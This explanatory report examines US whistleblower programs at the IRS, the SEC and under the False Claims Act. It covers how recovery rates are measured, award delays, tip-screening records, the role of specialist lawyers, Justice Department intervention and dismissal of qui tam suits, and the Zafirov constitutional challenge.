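In cases where it paid awards, the IRS had collected a cumulative $7.37 billion by September 2024 and more than $8 billion by July 2026. If the later total was close to $8 billion, the IRS was adding about $340 million a year, somewhat less than in 2024. The agency's enforcement activity fell in fiscal 2025 after it lost staff and used up extra funding, according to *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*, a Journal of Accountancy report on findings by the Treasury's tax inspector general. Fewer examiners in 2025 means fewer finished audits and so probably fewer awards, mostly toward the end of the decade.

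### What a recovery rate can mean

A program's "recovery rate" can mean the fraction of sanctions that the government collects. The IRS comes closest to publishing this. For claims it closed in 2024, $38.3 million in tax and penalties was still uncollected when the legal deadline passed. The IRS collected $474.7 million on claims it paid, which gives a collection rate of about 93%. In 2023, $88.6 million went uncollected, and the rate was about 79%. These rates leave out several billion dollars that the IRS has assessed and is still trying to collect.

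The SEC reported ordering $1.095 billion in relief and distributing $731 million to investors in fiscal 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026). The second figure is 67% of the first, but this isn't a collection rate, because money that reaches investors in one year can come from earlier years' cases.

The phrase can also mean the share of all fraud that the program recovers. Calculating that share requires an estimate of total fraud, including undetected fraud. Qui tam suits recovered $2.63 billion in fiscal 2024, a less distorted year than 2025. That would be 10% of annual fraud against the government if the total were $26 billion, and 1% if it were $263 billion. The recovery is also larger than the fraud behind it. If defendants typically settle for double the loss, the $2.63 billion represents about $1.3 billion of fraud, and both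 percentages halve.

Estimates of improper payments are a poor substitute for estimates of fraud because they include honest mistakes and missing paperwork. A program that caught every fraud would still seem to recover only part of the total. The tax program can at least be compared with a firm figure, total federal tax payments. Taxpayers paid $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025, and collections from whistleblower claims in 2024 equal about one dollar in every 11,000 of that. The program could be very good value and still make little difference to the government's revenue.

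In its third use, the phrase means the return on each public dollar spent. Supporters sometimes calculate this from awards alone, which gives $6.10 for each dollar paid to relators in qui tam suits and about $5.70 for each dollar the IRS program awards. These figures are just the reciprocal of the award share. If a law pays informants between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, a return calculated this way will always be between $3.30 and $6.70, whether the program is run well or badly.

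The real costs are mostly the time of investigators and lawyers, and none of the three agencies reports that time separately. The IRS reports that its Whistleblower Office grew from 49 to 84 employees in 2024, partly by absorbing a team from another division. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost about $17 million a year, while the Treasury kept $351 million after paying awards. This comparison leaves out the examiners outside the office who carry out the audits and could have been auditing other taxpayers. If their ordinary work would have brought in $200 million in the same hours, the program's gain that year was about $150 million, before the office's own costs.

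### Years between a tip and a payment

The IRS reports that in 2024 it paid mandatory awards an average of 48 days after every legal requirement for payment had been met, down from 67 days the year before. The Whistleblower Office's work on a claim, such as judging how much the informant contributed, took an average of 1.09 years, including those 48 days. This average excludes the time taken by audits, appeals and collection.

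Congress can also lengthen the wait by accident. A 2020 pandemic relief law let businesses use losses from 2018, 2019 and 2020 to reduce their taxes from up to five years earlier. Taxes that had seemed final could then change, so the IRS had to hold back awards that depended on them. The IRS expects average waiting times to rise because its pending claims are getting older.

Delay makes a reward worth less to an insider deciding whether to report. If the insider discounts future money at 5% a year, a 30% award paid after five years is worth the same as an immediate award of 23.5%. Paying faster would therefore have some of the same effect as raising the award share, and would cost the Treasury much less.

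The totals for any year are also a poor guide to how a program is working now, because they largely reflect earlier work. Awards in 2024, for example, largely reflect tips, audits and management decisions from years before. An agency that stopped following up tips could still announce good results for some time.

### What the agencies would have found anyway

The IRS's acting whistleblower director, Erick Martinez, said in 2026 that tips bring the agency information it "would not otherwise know about". This must be true of many tips, but the accounts credit a whistleblower with all the money in a successful claim, including money that might have come in without the tip.

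The SEC's record whistleblower award was $279 million. The whistleblower's information didn't start the investigation but widened the misconduct the Commission charged, according to an SEC official quoted in The Deep Dive's *SEC Issues Record $279 Million Whistleblower Award*. Awards are 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, which implies that the government collected between $930 million and $2.8 billion. Nobody outside the SEC can tell how much of that the government would have collected without the whistleblower.

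The award is a percentage of everything the Commission collects, including what it would have collected without the tip. If the Commission would have collected $600 million without a tip and collects $1 billion with it, the tip has added $400 million. A 30% award costs $300 million, so the net gain is $100 million, although the accounts would show $1 billion recovered and $700 million kept. If the Commission would have collected $800 million anyway, the tip would have added $200 million, less than the $300 million award.

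The Justice Department calculates a relator's share only on the part of a settlement that comes from the relator's claims, so relators don't collect on allegations they never made. This calculation can't show whether the government would have found the same fraud later without them.

The accounts can also understate what a tip achieved. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid about $2 million to someone whose tip opened an investigation into a suspected ongoing investment fraud and helped stop it and limit investors' losses. That year a group of whistleblowers shared about $12 million for information that helped expand an investigation. The smaller award may well have been for the more valuable tip, because money that investors never lost doesn't count as a recovery. The False Claims Act totals also leave out money that the department helps recover for state Medicaid programs, which provide health coverage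 for people on low incomes.

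## What screening records show about tip quality

Totals of money recovered cover only the tips that worked, which are a minority. In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips and gave awards to 48 people. In fiscal 2024 the IRS paid on about one in 20 of the claims it closed. Some tips fail for reasons unrelated to their quality, so these figures don't show that nearly all tips are worthless.

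### Four kinds of failure

Suppose several people write to a government agency about the same restaurant chain. A former cook says that it hides cash sales when it doesn't. This is a false tip, whether the cook lied or made an honest mistake. A neighbor says the owners must be cheating because they drive expensive cars. The neighbor may well be right, but the tip is unactionable because it gives an investigator nothing to check. The bookkeeper proves that the chain owes another $4,000. This tip is true but too small to pursue, because an audit would cost more than it brought in. Later the agency wins a large case against the chain, and a stranger who had only ever complained about a different company makes a frivolous award claim by asking for a share of the money.

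Each problem calls for a different remedy. Penalties for lying, as in the model of Buccirossi and colleagues, would discourage some false tips but do nothing about tips like the neighbor's. Clearer instructions or a lawyer's help might make an unactionable tip usable. Acting on the bookkeeper's tip would require more investigators, and the main remedy for frivolous claims is a quick way to reject them.

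Neither agency's annual report gives a count of false tips. An agency usually has to investigate a tip to learn that it is false, and both agencies drop most tips long before then.

### Tips and award claims at the SEC

The SEC's Office of Market Intelligence sorts tips along with all other incoming complaints. Award claims often come years later and go to the Office of the Whistleblower. Its staff ask the investigators what each claimant contributed, as the SEC (2024) explained in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley.

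The SEC denied awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025, and about 15% of those who received a final decision won an award. That rate covers only award claims, so it is little help in judging the quality of the 27,000 tips.

A denied award claim is weak evidence that the tip was dishonest. The SEC says it denies a claim if the person came forward only after an official request, if the information wasn't original, if investigators never received or used it, or if the person didn't submit it in the required way. Someone could send an accurate account of a real fraud and still be denied on any of these grounds.

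Sean McKessy, who ran the SEC's whistleblower program for its first five years, told the magazine Financial Advisor about a tip that needed a waiver to qualify for an award. An employee of a financial firm reported an ongoing fraud to another regulator, which investigated for two years and brought no charges. The employee then went to the SEC, which confirmed the fraud, fined the company and recovered money for investors. Under the SEC's rules the tip didn't count as voluntary, because the other regulator had already investigated. McKessy persuaded the Commission to waive the rule. Without the waiver, the claim would have been recorded as denied even though the tip led to a successful case.

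Whistleblower advocates complain that the SEC underuses its tip system and wrongly denies awards, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC’s Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers*. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld one denial because the SEC's rules were so ambiguous that it had to defer to the agency. At the hearing, one of the judges had called them "one of the sloppiest regulations I have ever seen."

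The share of successful claims has been falling. From October 2020 to April 2024, the SEC granted awards in 305 of 854 final orders, or 36%. The figure was 41% in fiscal 2022 and 32% in fiscal 2023. For fiscal 2025, Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts* counted 34 award orders (six without a stated amount) and 122 denials, an award rate of 22%. Claims may have become weaker or the SEC stricter. It may also have been clearing out old, hopeless claims, since it issued 198 preliminary decisions in 2025 under a shortened procedure.

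### The three-claim rule and the two mass filers

The Commission can permanently bar someone who files three or more award claims that it finds frivolous or lacking a plausible link between the person's tip and the case. It barred five people in fiscal 2025 and one the year before.

The rule counts award claims, so sending thousands of useless tips doesn't by itself use up the three chances. Two people sent about 12,000 of the SEC's tips in 2025. The same two had sent more than 14,000 in 2024, and about 7,000 in 2023 according to the law firm Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*

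| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | About 7,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2024 | About 25,000 | About 14,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The growth in 2024 came entirely from these two filers, which led Carlton Fields to suggest that the program was leveling off. In 2025 the total grew by only about 8%, but tips from everyone else rose by more than a third.

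Carlton Fields doubts that the mass filers' tips are useful. The SEC has not said whether it used any of the tips or has barred either filer.

### Why the IRS closes most claims without paying

The IRS uses a single form for tips and award claims, so every tip it logs is also a claim. It gives a separate claim number to each taxpayer an informant names. In fiscal 2024 it received 5,660 submissions and turned them into 14,926 claims. It closed 13,221 claims that year, some of them many years old, and reports why it closed them.

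| Outcome | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No actionable issue | 9,651 | 73% |
| Valid issue, but below the threshold for action | 1,451 | 11% |
| Paid | 700 | 5% |
| Valid issue, but too little or no time left to assess the tax | 613 | 5% |
| Anonymous, unsigned, incomplete or on no proper form | 288 | 2% |
| Referred to examiners, who took no action | 230 | 2% |
| Examined, with no change on the issue reported | 128 | 1% |
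| Other | 160 | 1% |

The largest group, claims without an actionable issue, is the least informative. The IRS describes actionable claims as "specific, timely, significant and credible", so a claim in this group could be vague, implausible or false, or it could accurately describe something legal. The neighbor's complaint and the cook's would probably both belong here.

In 2,064 cases, almost three times the number it paid, the IRS accepted that the informant had raised a valid issue but took no action, because the amount was too small for its limited resources or because time had run out. Counting these, the paid claims, and 44 others in which the IRS found money owed but never collected any, at least a fifth of the closed claims had some merit.

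Among claims that reached a completed examination, the IRS paid on 700, failed to collect on 44, and made no change on the informant's issue in 128. The success rate was about 85%, counting the uncollected claims as successes. The IRS examines only the most promising claims, so this rate can't be applied to the rest. It does suggest that screeners rarely send examiners bad tips. Screeners may still be rejecting good tips, but we can't tell from the closure figures.

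### Repeat filers at the IRS

The IRS complains more about persistent claimants than about dishonest ones. Some keep sending information that the agency has already told them it can't pursue, and some have filed hundreds of claims based entirely on public information. According to the IRS, the burden of these repeat claims "far outweigh[s] any benefit". Staff must reply to each one, keep records and sometimes defend a rejection in Tax Court.

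The IRS doesn't say how many claims come from repeat filers, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. In fiscal 2024, about 4,500 different people made 5,660 submissions, so roughly a fifth of submissions came from someone who had already filed that year. Some of those people surely had a second taxpayer to report, so nuisance filings are probably a minority of submissions, though they may take up far more than their share of staff time.

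The agency has so far tried to answer every claim. It says it is looking for ways to deal with duplicate and meritless ones more quickly.

### Rough tip yields

The SEC made 48 awards in 2025 and received 27,000 tips, a tip yield of 0.18%, or 0.32% without the two mass filers. Neither figure is very informative, because hardly any of the 48 winners can have sent their tips in 2025. A full investigation can last five years, according to Financial Advisor, and the claim window and award decision come after that. The decision alone took more than a year on average in 2022, down from nearly four years before late 2019 (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022)).

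Many of the 2025 awards probably came from tips submitted in 2021 or earlier. The SEC received 12,210 tips in 2021, and dividing the number of 2025 awards by that figure gives 0.39%, about twice the first estimate. People outside the agency can't make a much better estimate, because the SEC doesn't reveal when it received a winner's tip.

Many useful tips also earn no award, since a tip can help a case that ends in less than $1 million in sanctions. Law professor Alexander Platt's *Going Dark(er)* (2023) collects the SEC's yearly counts of open matters in which a tip had started an inquiry or gone to staff on an existing investigation. The count rose from over 600 in 2014 to over 1,300 in 2021. If a matter stays open for two to four years and involves one tip, 325 to 650 new matters began each year, or roughly 3–5% of the tips received in 2021. On this estimate, investigators look seriously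 at perhaps ten tips for every one that earns an award.

The IRS yield is easier to calculate, because paid and rejected claims appear in the same list of closures. The 5% figure still probably understates the share of claims that eventually succeed. Rejections happen fast and payments take years, so when the number of claims is growing, each year's closures include rejections from a large recent group of claims and payments from a smaller, older one. Suppose an agency rejects 90% of claims within a year and pays the other 10% after ten years. If it received 500 claims ten years ago and 1,000 this year, it now closes 900 rejections and 50 payments. Its yield appears to be about 5%, although 10% of claims eventually succeed.

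Counting paid claims overstates an informant's chances of an award, because one informant may name many related companies. The 700 paid claims led to only 105 awards. Awards equaled about 2% of the year's submissions, so an individual informant's chances are probably well below 5%.

An agency's capacity also limits its yield. WilmerHale reported 348 SEC enforcement actions for fiscal 2026. Even if each had come from a different whistleblower's tip, they would equal only 2.3% of the 15,000 tips that people other than the mass filers sent in 2025. If the number of tips doubled and the number of cases stayed the same, the yield would halve even if the new tips were as good as the old ones.

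### Who reads the tips

In April 2024 the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence had 22 attorneys, three accountants, three market surveillance specialists and two analysts, not counting managers, support staff and two borrowed attorneys. In fiscal 2023 it processed more than 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals, fewer than half of them from whistleblowers. That is about 1,300 for each of those 30 people, or five every working day. If they did nothing else, they could spend about an hour and a half on each, which is plenty of time for a neighbor's suspicions but very little for a complicated accounting fraud.

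The Office of the Whistleblower, which mostly handles award claims, grew from 8 attorneys in 2012 to 16 in April 2024. Tips have grown faster, and the SEC as a whole has since lost staff.

At the IRS, most of the backlog builds up after the initial evaluation. The agency had 31,852 open claims in September 2024, about 2.4 years' work at that year's closure rate. Only 1,987 were waiting for an initial evaluation, equal to about seven weeks of new claims. More than 13,000 were on hold until a related claim finished, and another 6,000 were with examiners and other specialists.

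The Whistleblower Office's extra staff should therefore help sort tips and pay awards but do little for audits. The IRS payroll fell from 99,628 people in 2024 to 80,967 in 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Provides Year in Review in 2025 Data Book*. With fewer examiners, the IRS will probably judge more valid claims too small to pursue.

### Platt's argument about lawyers

Platt argues in the journal article *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* that the SEC has in effect handed the job of sorting tips to private lawyers. He calculated that the agency received 49 whistleblower tips per working day in 2021. In his view, a small staff facing that many tips pays most attention to those from lawyers it knows.

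*The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) summarizes a study of award records through 2020 from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which runs a similar program for derivatives markets. The SEC made twice as many awards to people with lawyers as to people without, and paid them five times as much in total. Clients of a single firm received a fifth of the SEC's award money, and about a quarter went to clients of lawyers who used to work at the SEC. Lawyers who had won awards before did much better than first-timers.

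These lawyers typically take 30–40% of an award. Platt estimates that they and other intermediaries had received up to $300 million from the two programs. He argues that the SEC could have roughly quadrupled its tip-sorting staff with that money. He also warns about lawyers "wrapping mediocre tips in superficially compelling packaging", as quoted in a City Journal opinion piece.

The records fit his argument, but they also fit a more innocent explanation. Lawyers who are paid only from an award have good reason to turn away weak cases, so tips from people with lawyers should be better on average. Insiders with the most to lose also need a lawyer to stay anonymous. Some winners may have hired a lawyer only after the SEC announced its case, too late to affect whether anyone read the tip.

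To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many losing tips came from lawyers, which the SEC doesn't publish. If lawyers sent 10% of all tips and won two-thirds of the awards, their clients were about 18 times as likely to win as tipsters without a lawyer. If lawyers sent two-thirds of the tips, their clients were no more likely to win. Even an 18-fold advantage could come from better tips, so a fair test would compare similar tips with and without a lawyer.

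Platt points out that the SEC has become more secretive about its whistleblower data. Its 2022 report dropped the number of matters that used tips, the share of award winners who were company insiders (about 60% in 2021) and the share whose tips had prompted a new investigation or examination (56%). He lists staff shortages, indifference to accountability, unreliable data and a wish to hide something as possible reasons, but says it is impossible to know which is right. The figures are also missing from the 2025 report.

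Platt's most striking example is the SEC's $14 million award in 2022 to Carson Block, a short-seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls). Staff had concluded that he didn't qualify and that his information hadn't led to the successful case. The Commission overruled them, saying it disagreed with some of their conclusions and that waiving a filing deadline was in the public interest. Block's lawyer was the former SEC official whose clients had done best in Platt's data. This looks bad, but it concerns payment rather than Platt's larger claim, which is about whose tips get read.

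### Replies from the SEC and whistleblower lawyers

In the SEC's letter to Grassley, Creola Kelly, then head of the Office of the Whistleblower, called the program a "tremendous success" and described several layers of review. When a case ends, the office asks the investigators who might deserve an award, which gives whistleblowers without lawyers some help. The SEC's inspector general made eight recommendations in 2022, mostly about planning for growth and improving records, and by 2024 had accepted the office's response to all of them. Kelly didn't say how often the office that sorts tips passes one on, or whether tips from lawyers fare better.

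McKessy responded to complaints about inconsistent awards by saying that such awards may look bad to the public but almost always depend on the facts of the case. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer who represented Whistleblower Network News in obtaining the SEC's records, said the documents "demonstrate the inaccuracy" of claims that the program enriches fraudsters and a few well-connected lawyers, according to JD Supra's *Takeaways from the SEC Whistleblower Office’s Annual Report*. Kohn earns a living from these programs and McKessy used to run one, so their statements don't settle the matter. Platt's data on awards can't settle it either, because they contain no rejected tips.

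### Tips written with AI

Neither the SEC's 2025 report nor the IRS's 2024 report gives the number of tips people wrote with AI. AI could have contributed to the 2025 rise in SEC tips from ordinary filers, but market scams or publicity about large awards could explain it just as well. The two mass filers together sent more than 30 tips a day, which suggests some kind of copying or automation. They were already sending thousands in 2023.

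AI could help an honest bookkeeper set out evidence clearly, but it could also make a vague suspicion read as if a lawyer had written it. Screeners who judge tips by their presentation would then make more mistakes. The IRS is probably more vulnerable than the SEC to a surge of claims that take little effort to write, because it tries to answer every claim and may have to defend a rejection in court, while the SEC doesn't owe a tipster a decision until that person applies for an award.

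## What court files show about private suits

The SEC doesn't publish the tips it rejects, so nobody outside the agency can check whether it rejects good ones. Qui tam suits are easier to study because relators file them in federal court, where even a failed suit usually leaves a record. The Justice Department also tracks how each suit ended.

David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, obtained the department's data through freedom-of-information requests and matched them with the courts' electronic dockets. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Engstrom 2013) uses more than 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011 to examine how the department chooses which suits to join. It leaves out about 3,000 others that were still under seal, many because the department hadn't finished investigating them. Engstrom expects this omission to make intervention look somewhat more common than it was.

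### How suits end

The department intervened in about a quarter of the suits, and the result depended heavily on that decision.

| Suits filed 1986–2011 | Department intervened | Department declined |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suits | About 25% | About 75% |
| Suits that recovered money | About 90% | About 10% |
| Money recovered | $24 billion (94%) | $1.5 billion (6%) |

Of every 100 suits, 22 or 23 succeeded with the department's help and seven or eight without it. Suits the department declined to join made up about a quarter of the successes but brought in very little of the money.

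Part of the gap comes from how Engstrom sorted the cases. He counts a case as an intervention if the department settled it before formally deciding whether to join. He counts a case as declined if the relator dropped it before that decision, which happened 312 times, because former officials said that relators nearly always quit after hearing that the department would decline. Both choices are reasonable, but they add early successes to the interventions and early failures to the declined cases. Relators' lawyers also complain that the department sometimes joins a case only just before a settlement.

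Newer figures come mostly from lawyers who defend companies. Kramer Levin's *What New Data on FCA Enforcement Tells Us* reports that the intervention rate rose from 28% in the first year of the first Trump administration to 41% in its last, and was 36% in the first eight months under Biden. These rates leave out suits that relators dropped before the intervention decision. If relators dropped about 8%, as in the older data, the Biden figure would be 33% by Engstrom's method. The firm also warns that it could count only finished cases, and that intervened suits tend to finish sooner, which makes recent rates look too high. The department's memorandum gives a rate below 25%, so the rise may be smaller than it seems.

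Defendants appear to be losing more often. Kramer Levin's *Digging Into FCA Stats, Part 2* reports that 76% of the qui tam suits that ended in fiscal 2010 ended without any payment, compared with 67% in 2019 and 61% in the first half of 2020. The share of declined suits that recovered something rose from 9% to 15%. By the end of fiscal 2024, declined suits had brought in about 10% of all qui tam money since 1986, up from 6% in the older data. Including fiscal 2025 would raise that to 13%, but defendants may never pay much of that year's total.

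### Does the department pick the best suits?

The department may be good at spotting strong cases, or its help may turn ordinary cases into winners. It can compel testimony, get documents from the agency that lost the money, and threaten to ban a company from government business, which would put many contractors out of business. Some judges also treat the department's decision not to join a suit as a sign that the case is weak, which would make declined suits fail more often even when the department misjudged them.

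Engstrom used a court ruling to look into this. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *Killingsworth* that if the department had not intervened in a suit, it could block the relator's settlement only for good cause. Elsewhere the department generally had an outright veto. It values that veto because a relator can get a larger settlement by signing away claims that belong to the government. After the ruling, the department was about 14 percentage points more likely to intervene in suits in the western states, other things being equal.

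These extra suits would be as good as those the department would have joined anyway if it chose at random, but weaker if it took the best suits first. In the second case, average recoveries in intervened and declined suits would move closer together. The gap did shrink, by about $29 million compared with the rest of the country, which suggests that the department can tell strong suits from weak ones. This evidence is thin, because the result was no longer statistically significant when Engstrom measured recoveries on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to a few huge cases.

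Heese, Krishnan and Ramasubramanian (2021) also found that the department prefers cases that it is more likely to win and that have more money at stake, and concluded that its performance measures influence its choices. Recoveries in Engstrom's data jump in the months before September 30, when the fiscal year ends and the department adds up its annual total.

The suits that are easiest to win or worth the most aren't necessarily the most deserving. The department was about 7 percentage points less likely to join a suit against a Fortune 100 company and 8 points less likely if the defendant was a top-50 defense contractor. It may avoid defendants that can afford a long fight, or it may be unable to credibly threaten to stop buying from the only firm that makes a particular submarine. Relators may also file weaker suits against rich companies. The department also joined fewer suits when its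 lawyers were busier.

Politics seems to affect the government's decisions to join suits less than critics have claimed. The party in the White House made no detectable difference to intervention rates overall. Some accused the George W. Bush administration of neglecting suits over contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan. In its last two years it did join a smaller share of these than of other defense suits, but it made only eight such decisions and joined one suit.

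### Specialist firms and repeat relators

In Engstrom's 2013 data, firms with at least ten earlier suits handled only 11% of cases, though critics of qui tam often blame a small group of professional relators and specialist lawyers. About half the cases involved no firm with any earlier suit.

Engstrom (2012), in *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, found that specialist firms succeed more often than less experienced ones and expose larger frauds. Firms with ten or more earlier suits were also about 9 percentage points more likely than first-timers to win intervention. This resembles Platt's finding about SEC awards, but these data include losing suits, so the specialists' advantage can't come only from filing more. It could still come from choosing better clients, since nobody can directly observe how strong a case was at the start. Engstrom worries that the department, which has too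 few lawyers of its own, is helping the relators who need it least.

About 16% of the suits came from someone who had sued before. These repeat relators were roughly 10 percentage points less likely to win intervention and won less often, but they recovered substantially more when they did win. *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (Tushnet, 2012) reports that business competitors, by contrast, often succeed but recover little, perhaps because they use the suit as one tactic in a wider commercial dispute.

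### Are declined suits frivolous?

The defense lawyers Bucholtz and Haas argue that "many, if not most" declined suits are meritless, and they can cite considerable evidence from court records. HSF Kramer's *Digging Into FCA Stats, Part 3* (2021) reports that relators won money in only four of the 28 declined suits that went to a jury. The government recovered nothing in 90% of the declined suits that reached an appeals court. Of the declined suits that did recover money, 60% recovered $1 million or less, and some defendants may have paid only because it cost less than continuing to litigate. HSF Kramer also found that most of the time companies and courts spend on declined suits goes to those that end in dismissal.

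A frivolous claim has no reasonable basis, but a suit can fail for many other reasons. In a random sample of 460 suits, Engstrom found that relators dropped about 60% of declined suits without further litigation. If the 10% of declined suits in which relators recovered money all came from the remaining 40%, then about one in four of the declined suits they pursued succeeded.

Cost alone could explain many of the dropped suits. Suppose a suit could recover $5 million and would cost the relator and lawyer $300,000. With the department's help, a 90% chance of winning and a 20% share, the suit is worth $900,000 to them on average, before costs. Without it, a 10% chance and a 30% share make the suit worth $150,000. That is less than the case would cost them, so they would drop it even if the complaint were entirely true.

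The *Killingsworth* ruling also suggests that a suit isn't necessarily frivolous when the government declines to intervene. About one in seven suits in the western states won an intervention that the same suit probably wouldn't have won elsewhere.

Relators have also recovered large sums in some declined suits. They won $67.5 million from the University of Phoenix in 2009, $57.7 million from the student-loan company Nelnet in 2010 and $85 million from the medical supplier Medline in 2011. The $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen would far exceed these recoveries if it survives. In 2021, two defense lawyers proposed that the department should consider dismissing every suit it declines. DeMar and Brooker (2021), in *FCA Relator Pursuit Of DOJ's Declined Cases Is Vital*, called the argument behind the proposal "both false and dangerous". They represent relators, so they have as much of a stake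 as the defense lawyers do.

Critics also charge that big awards have set off a "gold rush" of opportunistic suits. If so, later suits should do worse than earlier ones, and at first glance they do. *Private Enforcement's Pathways* (Engstrom 2014) reports that nearly 50% of suits filed between 1987 and 1995 recovered money, compared with about 33% of those filed between 1996 and 2003 and 20% or less of those filed after that.

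Most of the later fall in the average recovery per suit comes from the data, because losing suits end sooner. Among suits that closed in 2011, winners had spent an average of 1,484 days under investigation and losers 524, so any recent group of finished suits contains too many losers. When Engstrom left out suits filed after 2008, the average declined only slightly. It may not have declined at all, because many early failures are still under seal and missing from the data.

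That contradicts the idea of a gold rush up to 2008, but it is weak evidence about the present. Relators were then filing about 400 suits a year. They filed 980 in fiscal 2024, according to the Department of Justice, and 1,297 the year after. Most of those recent suits haven't ended.

Many disputed suits fall in a gray area between fraud and rule-breaking. A relator may argue, for instance, that a hospital's bills were false because it had broken a separate law against paying doctors for referrals, even though patients got the treatment it billed for. Critics thought this theory stretched the False Claims Act beyond what Congress intended, and relators litigated it for nearly twenty years before Congress endorsed it. The outcome of such a suit depends on how a court interprets the law. Defendants find these suits so threatening because the relator might win, so it is misleading to call them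 frivolous.

### Filters on weak suits

A court can order a losing relator to pay the defendant's legal fees, but this rule does little to deter weak suits because it covers only clearly frivolous or harassing ones. If the defense costs $500,000 and a judge would order payment in one of every 50 losing suits, the relator's expected cost is $10,000, far less than the relator's own side will probably spend on the case. The cost of litigating must therefore deter more weak suits than the fee rule.

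The requirement to plead fraud in detail is stricter. Under Rule 9(b) of the federal court rules, a complaint must describe the fraud "with particularity", which in practice means who did what, when, where and how. A billing clerk can attach the false invoices, but a nurse who saw patients receive needless treatment may never have seen a bill. Appeals courts differ on whether such a relator must identify an actual false claim or can instead describe the scheme in enough detail to make false claims a near certainty. Courts that require an actual claim dismiss vague accusations, along with some true ones from people who don't work in billing.

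The first-to-file and public-disclosure bars remove suits that give the government no new information, even though some of these suits, such as one copied from a newspaper story, may be accurate. While a complaint with little detail is pending, the first-to-file bar may also block a better one filed later.

### Relators without inside knowledge

These rules matter most for relators who have never worked for the defendant. In 1997 the oil magnate Jack Grynberg filed about 60 suits alleging that much of the oil and gas industry was underpaying royalties to the government. A 2002 suit in Connecticut named 4,000 defendants and accused seemingly every hospital in the region of overbilling for radiology. Engstrom finds that the average number of defendants per case rose from about 1.5 to more than three before leveling off around 2000, and suggests that judges may have lost patience. In a suit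 against more than 400 medical suppliers, the department pursued claims against seven, and in 2011 an appeals court said the claims against the rest "presumably lacked merit".

Other outsiders search large data sets for signs of fraud. Integra Med Analytics, a company that analyzes Medicare billing data, sued the Texas hospital group Baylor Scott & White because the group's hospitals unusually often recorded certain diagnoses that bring higher payments. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the dismissal of the case because the pattern could have arisen innocently if Baylor had been quicker than other hospitals to follow Medicare's guidance on recording diagnoses.

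That case shows the main weakness of data mining. The False Claims Act punishes people who *knowingly* submit false claims, and a statistical oddity can't show what anyone knew, though an insider often can. Data miners can compare hundreds of hospitals, while a nurse or clerk sees only one. But the government has the same data and could run the comparison itself without paying anyone a share.

Data miners may have filed many of the additional suits outside health care and defense in recent years, since records of pandemic loans to businesses are public. The department's yearly statistics don't separate outsiders from insiders, so they can't confirm this.

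### The power to dismiss

The law lets the department dismiss a suit over the relator's objection, so it could remove bad suits itself. It almost never did so in the first 25 years after the 1986 reform. Engstrom found no such dismissal in the sample of 460 suits, and a search of all the dockets found only 30, or fewer than one in 100. Nearly all of those 30 involved the first-to-file or public-disclosure bars or classified information, and hardly any were dismissed because the case was weak.

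The department has little reason to seek dismissal of more declined suits. A declined suit with a 10% chance of recovering $5 million is worth about $350,000 to the government on average, because the government keeps at least 70% if the relator wins. The relator's side does nearly all the work. Seeking dismissal would take the department's lawyers time and give up that expected recovery. If the suit continues, the defendant bears the cost, and a judge can still dismiss it later.

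To change these incentives, Engstrom suggests that Congress could make the department share liability for defendants' legal fees when a declined suit fails. Congress could also set a minimum recovery of, say, $200,000 and have the department pay the difference when a declined suit brings in less.

In a 2018 memo named after the official Michael Granston, the department told government lawyers to consider dismissing private suits more often and listed reasons to do so, including lack of merit and the cost to the government. The department then pushed for more dismissals, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2019). In 2023, the Supreme Court's decision in *Polansky* made dismissals easier to obtain.

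Jesse Polansky, a doctor, accused a consulting company of helping hospitals bill Medicare for inpatient stays when cheaper outpatient care would have been enough. The Justice Department declined the case. After years of litigation, it decided that the burden of producing documents outweighed what the suit was likely to recover, and asked the court to dismiss it. Courts had disagreed about how much justification the department needed for such a request. The Supreme Court held that the department must intervene first, which it can do late in a case if it shows good cause. Once it has intervened, judges should grant a reasoned request to dismiss in all but the most exceptional cases.

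Even with this stronger power, the department still rarely dismisses suits or vetoes settlements, according to a note Li wrote in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* after *Polansky*. Li argues that the department could lose the whole qui tam system as a result.

### The constitutional dispute

Li's concern is about Article II of the Constitution. Relators sue in the government's name although nobody in the government chose them, and defendants argue that this violates three of the article's clauses. The Vesting Clause gives executive power to the president, the Take Care Clause requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the Appointments Clause governs how officers of the United States get their posts.

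The constitutional dispute over qui tam suits intensified with an ordinary case. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies, alleging that they gave Medicare false diagnosis codes to collect higher payments. The Justice Department declined to take over the suit. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle of the federal district court in Florida dismissed it. As Crowell & Moring's *Next Stop, Supreme Court* (2026) explains, she relied on a Supreme Court test under which a federal officer is someone who exercises significant authority and holds a continuing position established by law. She found that relators meet both parts of the test and held the qui tam provisions unconstitutional because relators appoint themselves.

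On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Florida, vacated that ruling because relators don't hold a continuing position. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

- A relator's role ends with the case, even if the case lasts for years.
- The payment is a single share that depends on winning, while an officer receives regular pay from public funds.
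- The role belongs to one person, so nobody else can step in if the relator leaves.

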